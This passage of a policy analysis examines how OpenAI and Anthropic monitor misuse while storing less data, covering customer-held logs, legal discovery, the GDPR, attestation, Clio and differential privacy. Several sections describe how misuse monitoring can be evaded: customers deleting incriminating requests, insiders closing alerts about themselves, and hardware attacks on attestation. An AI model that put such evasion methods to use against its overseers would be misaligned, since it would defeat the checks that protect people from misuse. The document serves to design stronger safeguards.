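Neither system removes the need to store text. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research points out that software cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. A hospital that moves from ordinary ZDR to either system will therefore have a log of prompts it might never have kept before.

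For patients, a log held by the hospital is still a large improvement on one held by the developer, because the hospital already has their medical records and employs people with permission to read them. But the log may contain things the records don't, such as a nurse's first draft or a question about a mistake. If a patient sues the hospital, her lawyers could ask for the log.

It is less clear whether someone suing the developer could obtain the same log. American court rules let a party demand documents in its opponent's "possession, custody, or control". A newspaper could argue that OpenAI controls any log its software can read, and OpenAI could answer that the customer owns the storage and can cut off access. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* noted that neither company had addressed this question. The newspaper could also try to subpoena the customer.

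The same article distinguishes between data that a company's employees cannot see and data that its systems cannot see. Both developers promise only that their employees cannot see the data. Their software has to read the text to analyse it, even if the customer encrypts it in storage.

Under the GDPR, a company can be a controller without seeing the data. In a 2018 case about notes that Jehovah's Witnesses took while preaching door to door, the EU Court of Justice held that organisations can be jointly responsible for personal data even if one of them has no access to it. A developer that decides what its software looks for, and requires customers to run it, might share responsibility with them. But it would have a much stronger case in the balancing test, because its staff could not read anyone's prompts.

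### When the customer is the suspect

The customer is often the best recipient for an alert. If someone has stolen the hospital's access key, the hospital can cancel it and check what else the thief has reached. Its staff would also know whether the strange requests came from a security test they had ordered, which an outside reviewer might take days to find out.

If criminals have set up a company to gain access to the model, they will learn from an alert sent to that company that the monitoring software has detected them. They could then change their method or move to another account. A rogue employee on the company's security team could close an alert about himself.

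OpenAI can partly address this, because it receives the category and severity of each flag and can suspend the account without reading any content. Anthropic says its flags go directly to the customer, but does not explain in its announcement what it receives itself. Its real-time classifiers check each request and should still catch openly harmful ones. But if Anthropic receives no signal about patterns across requests, a dishonest customer could ignore the safety cases sent to it.

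A customer that controls the storage might also delete its most incriminating requests before the software reads them. To detect this, the developer could keep a hash of each exchange, a short code computed from the text. If the customer changed the text, the code would no longer match, and if the customer deleted it, the developer would have a hash with no corresponding text. The developer could not recover the conversation from the hash, but it could suspend a customer that failed to explain the missing text.

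The developer can reduce the danger further by vetting customers before offering them these systems. Both companies already restrict the systems to eligible customers. Vetting will not stop a determined state intelligence service with a convincing front company, so the developer needs at least a limited signal of its own.

### Proving what the software does

A customer that lets a developer's software read its confidential text needs to know that the software sends out only what the developer has promised. Two related technologies, confidential computing and remote attestation, can provide some proof of this. Neither company promised them in its announcement. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that they can provide stronger and more auditable guarantees than a policy can.

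Ordinary encryption protects text in storage or moving across a network. A program normally has to decrypt the text to analyse it, and whoever controls the server may then be able to copy it. Confidential computing uses special chip features to run the program in an isolated area of memory. The chip encrypts this area and blocks the server's administrators from reading it.

Remote attestation lets the customer check which program is running there:

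1. The chip computes a hash of the software in the protected area, which works as a fingerprint.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer can vouch for.
3. The customer's system checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version an auditor has inspected.
4. If they match, the system releases the key that decrypts the log, and only the protected program can use it.

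If the developer secretly added a line of code that copied every prompt to its own servers, the fingerprint would change and the customer's system would not release the key. A contract could only let the customer sue after discovering the copying.

Attestation proves which software is running, but someone still has to establish that the software is acceptable. An auditor could read the code to confirm that the software sends out only a category and a severity, but the classifier is harder to inspect because it is a large collection of numbers. Attestation can show that it is the same classifier the auditor tested last month, but not that it will treat every nurse's question fairly.

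Even a very small signal can reveal something sensitive. Eight categories and four levels of severity give 32 possible alerts, so an alert carries only five bits of information, too little to reconstruct a letter. But if the developer added a category for employees who leak information to journalists, one alert would be enough to endanger a source. The auditor therefore has to check the list of categories as well as the size of the signal.

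Software updates, which Tetali lists as an open challenge, cause another difficulty because each one changes the fingerprint. If every customer has to approve a new version, the developer may be unable to respond quickly to a new attack, but if customers accept updates automatically, attestation protects them much less. A public record of every version would be a reasonable compromise. The developer could update at once, and auditors could later find out exactly what it had run.

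Customers also have to trust the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected systems made by Intel and AMD. The attack required physical access to the server, which limits the danger from outside hackers. But the developer or its cloud provider has that access, and the customer is relying on attestation for protection from them.

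*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reported that neither company had published an independent audit of its design. Such an audit would be useful even without attestation, although it would show only what the company was running at the time.

### Clio and the study of patterns

Developers can also learn about misuse from summaries of many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues described Anthropic's system for this, Clio, in a December 2024 paper. Clio uses Claude to extract features such as the topic from each conversation, groups similar conversations, and writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details. It drops groups with too few people. Staff can browse the summaries without opening the conversations.

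In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In real use, it helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used similar prompts. Clio also revealed mistakes by the company's classifiers, such as flagging people who had uploaded their own CVs.

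Some of Anthropic's arguments for keeping conversations do not require reviewers to read randomly chosen conversations. A developer could use a system like Clio to find out which harmless subjects trigger its classifiers, or how common a new kind of abuse has become.

Clio has limits as a replacement for a misuse-monitoring log. It reduces how much text people read, but not how much the company has to collect. Because it drops small groups, it could miss one person planning a poisoning. And to ban the spam network, Anthropic had to trace the group back to individual accounts, which it lets a small number of authorised staff do for safety work.

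Clio's privacy protections also rely largely on Claude recognising and omitting private details, which it can fail to do. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at Google proposed Urania, a similar system that uses differential privacy. This is a mathematical guarantee, usually achieved by adding random noise, that a published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. In the basic version, a parameter called epsilon limits how much that likelihood can change. If epsilon is 0.1, including the nurse's chats can make any particular summary at most about 11% more likely.

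A system that hides whether any one person took part is valuable for research and public statistics. It is less useful for enforcement, because it cannot identify the person to ban.

### Whether developers still need their own logs

Under the GDPR's necessity test, a developer may not keep a readable log if a less intrusive method would work about as well. Article 25 also requires developers to design systems with data protection in mind, taking account of the state of the art and the cost, both at the start and for as long as the processing continues. A log that was necessary in June 2026 can therefore become unnecessary once a less intrusive method works about as well.

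OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer monitoring across many requests without routine review by their own staff. This makes it harder to argue that a more intrusive log elsewhere is the only option. In Breyer's case, the German government's log-free websites counted against logging in the same way.

Anthropic's temporary exception weakens its case further. In an August risk report that Axios quoted, the company called 30-day retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Within weeks, it offered selected customers its most capable general model without retention. Anthropic could fairly reply that it had chosen customers it trusted, for internal uses only and for a few months, but this would mean that the need for a log depends on the customer and the use as well as on the model.

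The strongest argument for a log held by the developer is that it can reveal attacks spread across several customers. Suppose a detector needs 20 related requests, and an attacker uses keys stolen from ten companies to send six requests through each. A log covering all ten companies would contain 60 requests, but each company's own log would contain only six. Pogorelec mentions an operation, described in Anthropic's September threat report, that targeted about 50 organisations and used an AI agent that delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. If the people behind such an operation also used many customers' accounts, each customer's log might show only a fragment of it.

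Even this does not necessarily justify a readable log of everything. The monitoring software could instead share narrow clues between customers, such as the address of a server used in an attack. Anthropic's central log might not solve the problem, because the company's data processing addendum restricts combining customers' data.

There is also little evidence yet about how well the new systems work. Neither developer has published detection rates, and EFS entered public beta only in November. A developer could settle much of the question by planting simulated attacks in test accounts. If monitoring caught 90 out of 100 attacks with a central log and 88 with customer-held logs, it would be hard to justify the central log for two more detections. If it caught only 50 with customer-held logs, the developer would have a good reason to keep the central log until it had improved the customer-held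 system.

Regulators should also weigh the drawbacks of a central log, including that it can deter people from using the model for worthwhile work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's secret questions.

When a large business can store and review its own data, a developer that wants to keep a readable log should now have to show what monitoring would miss without it. Small businesses are a harder case because they may not be able to afford to run their own storage and check alerts. OpenAI's plan to store text under keys that the customer controls could solve the storage problem. A developer should refuse a small clinic either option only because of a specific risk, not because the clinic buys too little.

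### Consumers

Neither company offers its new system to people with personal accounts. OpenAI told reporters that PSP is currently for eligible enterprise and API customers. It left the data settings for its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans unchanged. Anthropic describes consumers as "unaffected" by the rule for its most capable models because it already keeps their conversations. In these statements, neither company explains why consumers could not have better arrangements.

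The difference exists for practical reasons. Most people do not have a cloud storage account to connect to a monitoring system, and many want the company to keep their chat history. The main difficulty is that a consumer is both the customer and the possible suspect. If the software sent an alert only to a man who was planning to kill his former girlfriend, he would learn that it had detected his plan, and nobody else would know.

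The developer would therefore have to receive the alert, and a category and severity would not be enough to decide whether to call the police. OpenAI's reviewers need to read a threat in context to distinguish a plan from a novel and to clear innocent users such as the nurse.

But that is a reason to let reviewers open flagged chats, not to make every chat readable. A developer could encrypt consumers' conversations with keys that its staff cannot ordinarily use and have automated software scan them in a protected environment. If the software found a serious risk, it could release only the flagged exchange to a reviewer, who would need a second person's approval to open anything else. Users would not have to run their own storage.

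Such a system would cost more to build, and it would need a way to handle lost phones and forgotten passwords if users held some of the keys. Temporary chats would be the easiest place to start. Their users have already declined a saved history, so the developer would not need to show them the text again, and OpenAI and Anthropic keep a copy for 30 days mainly for safety.
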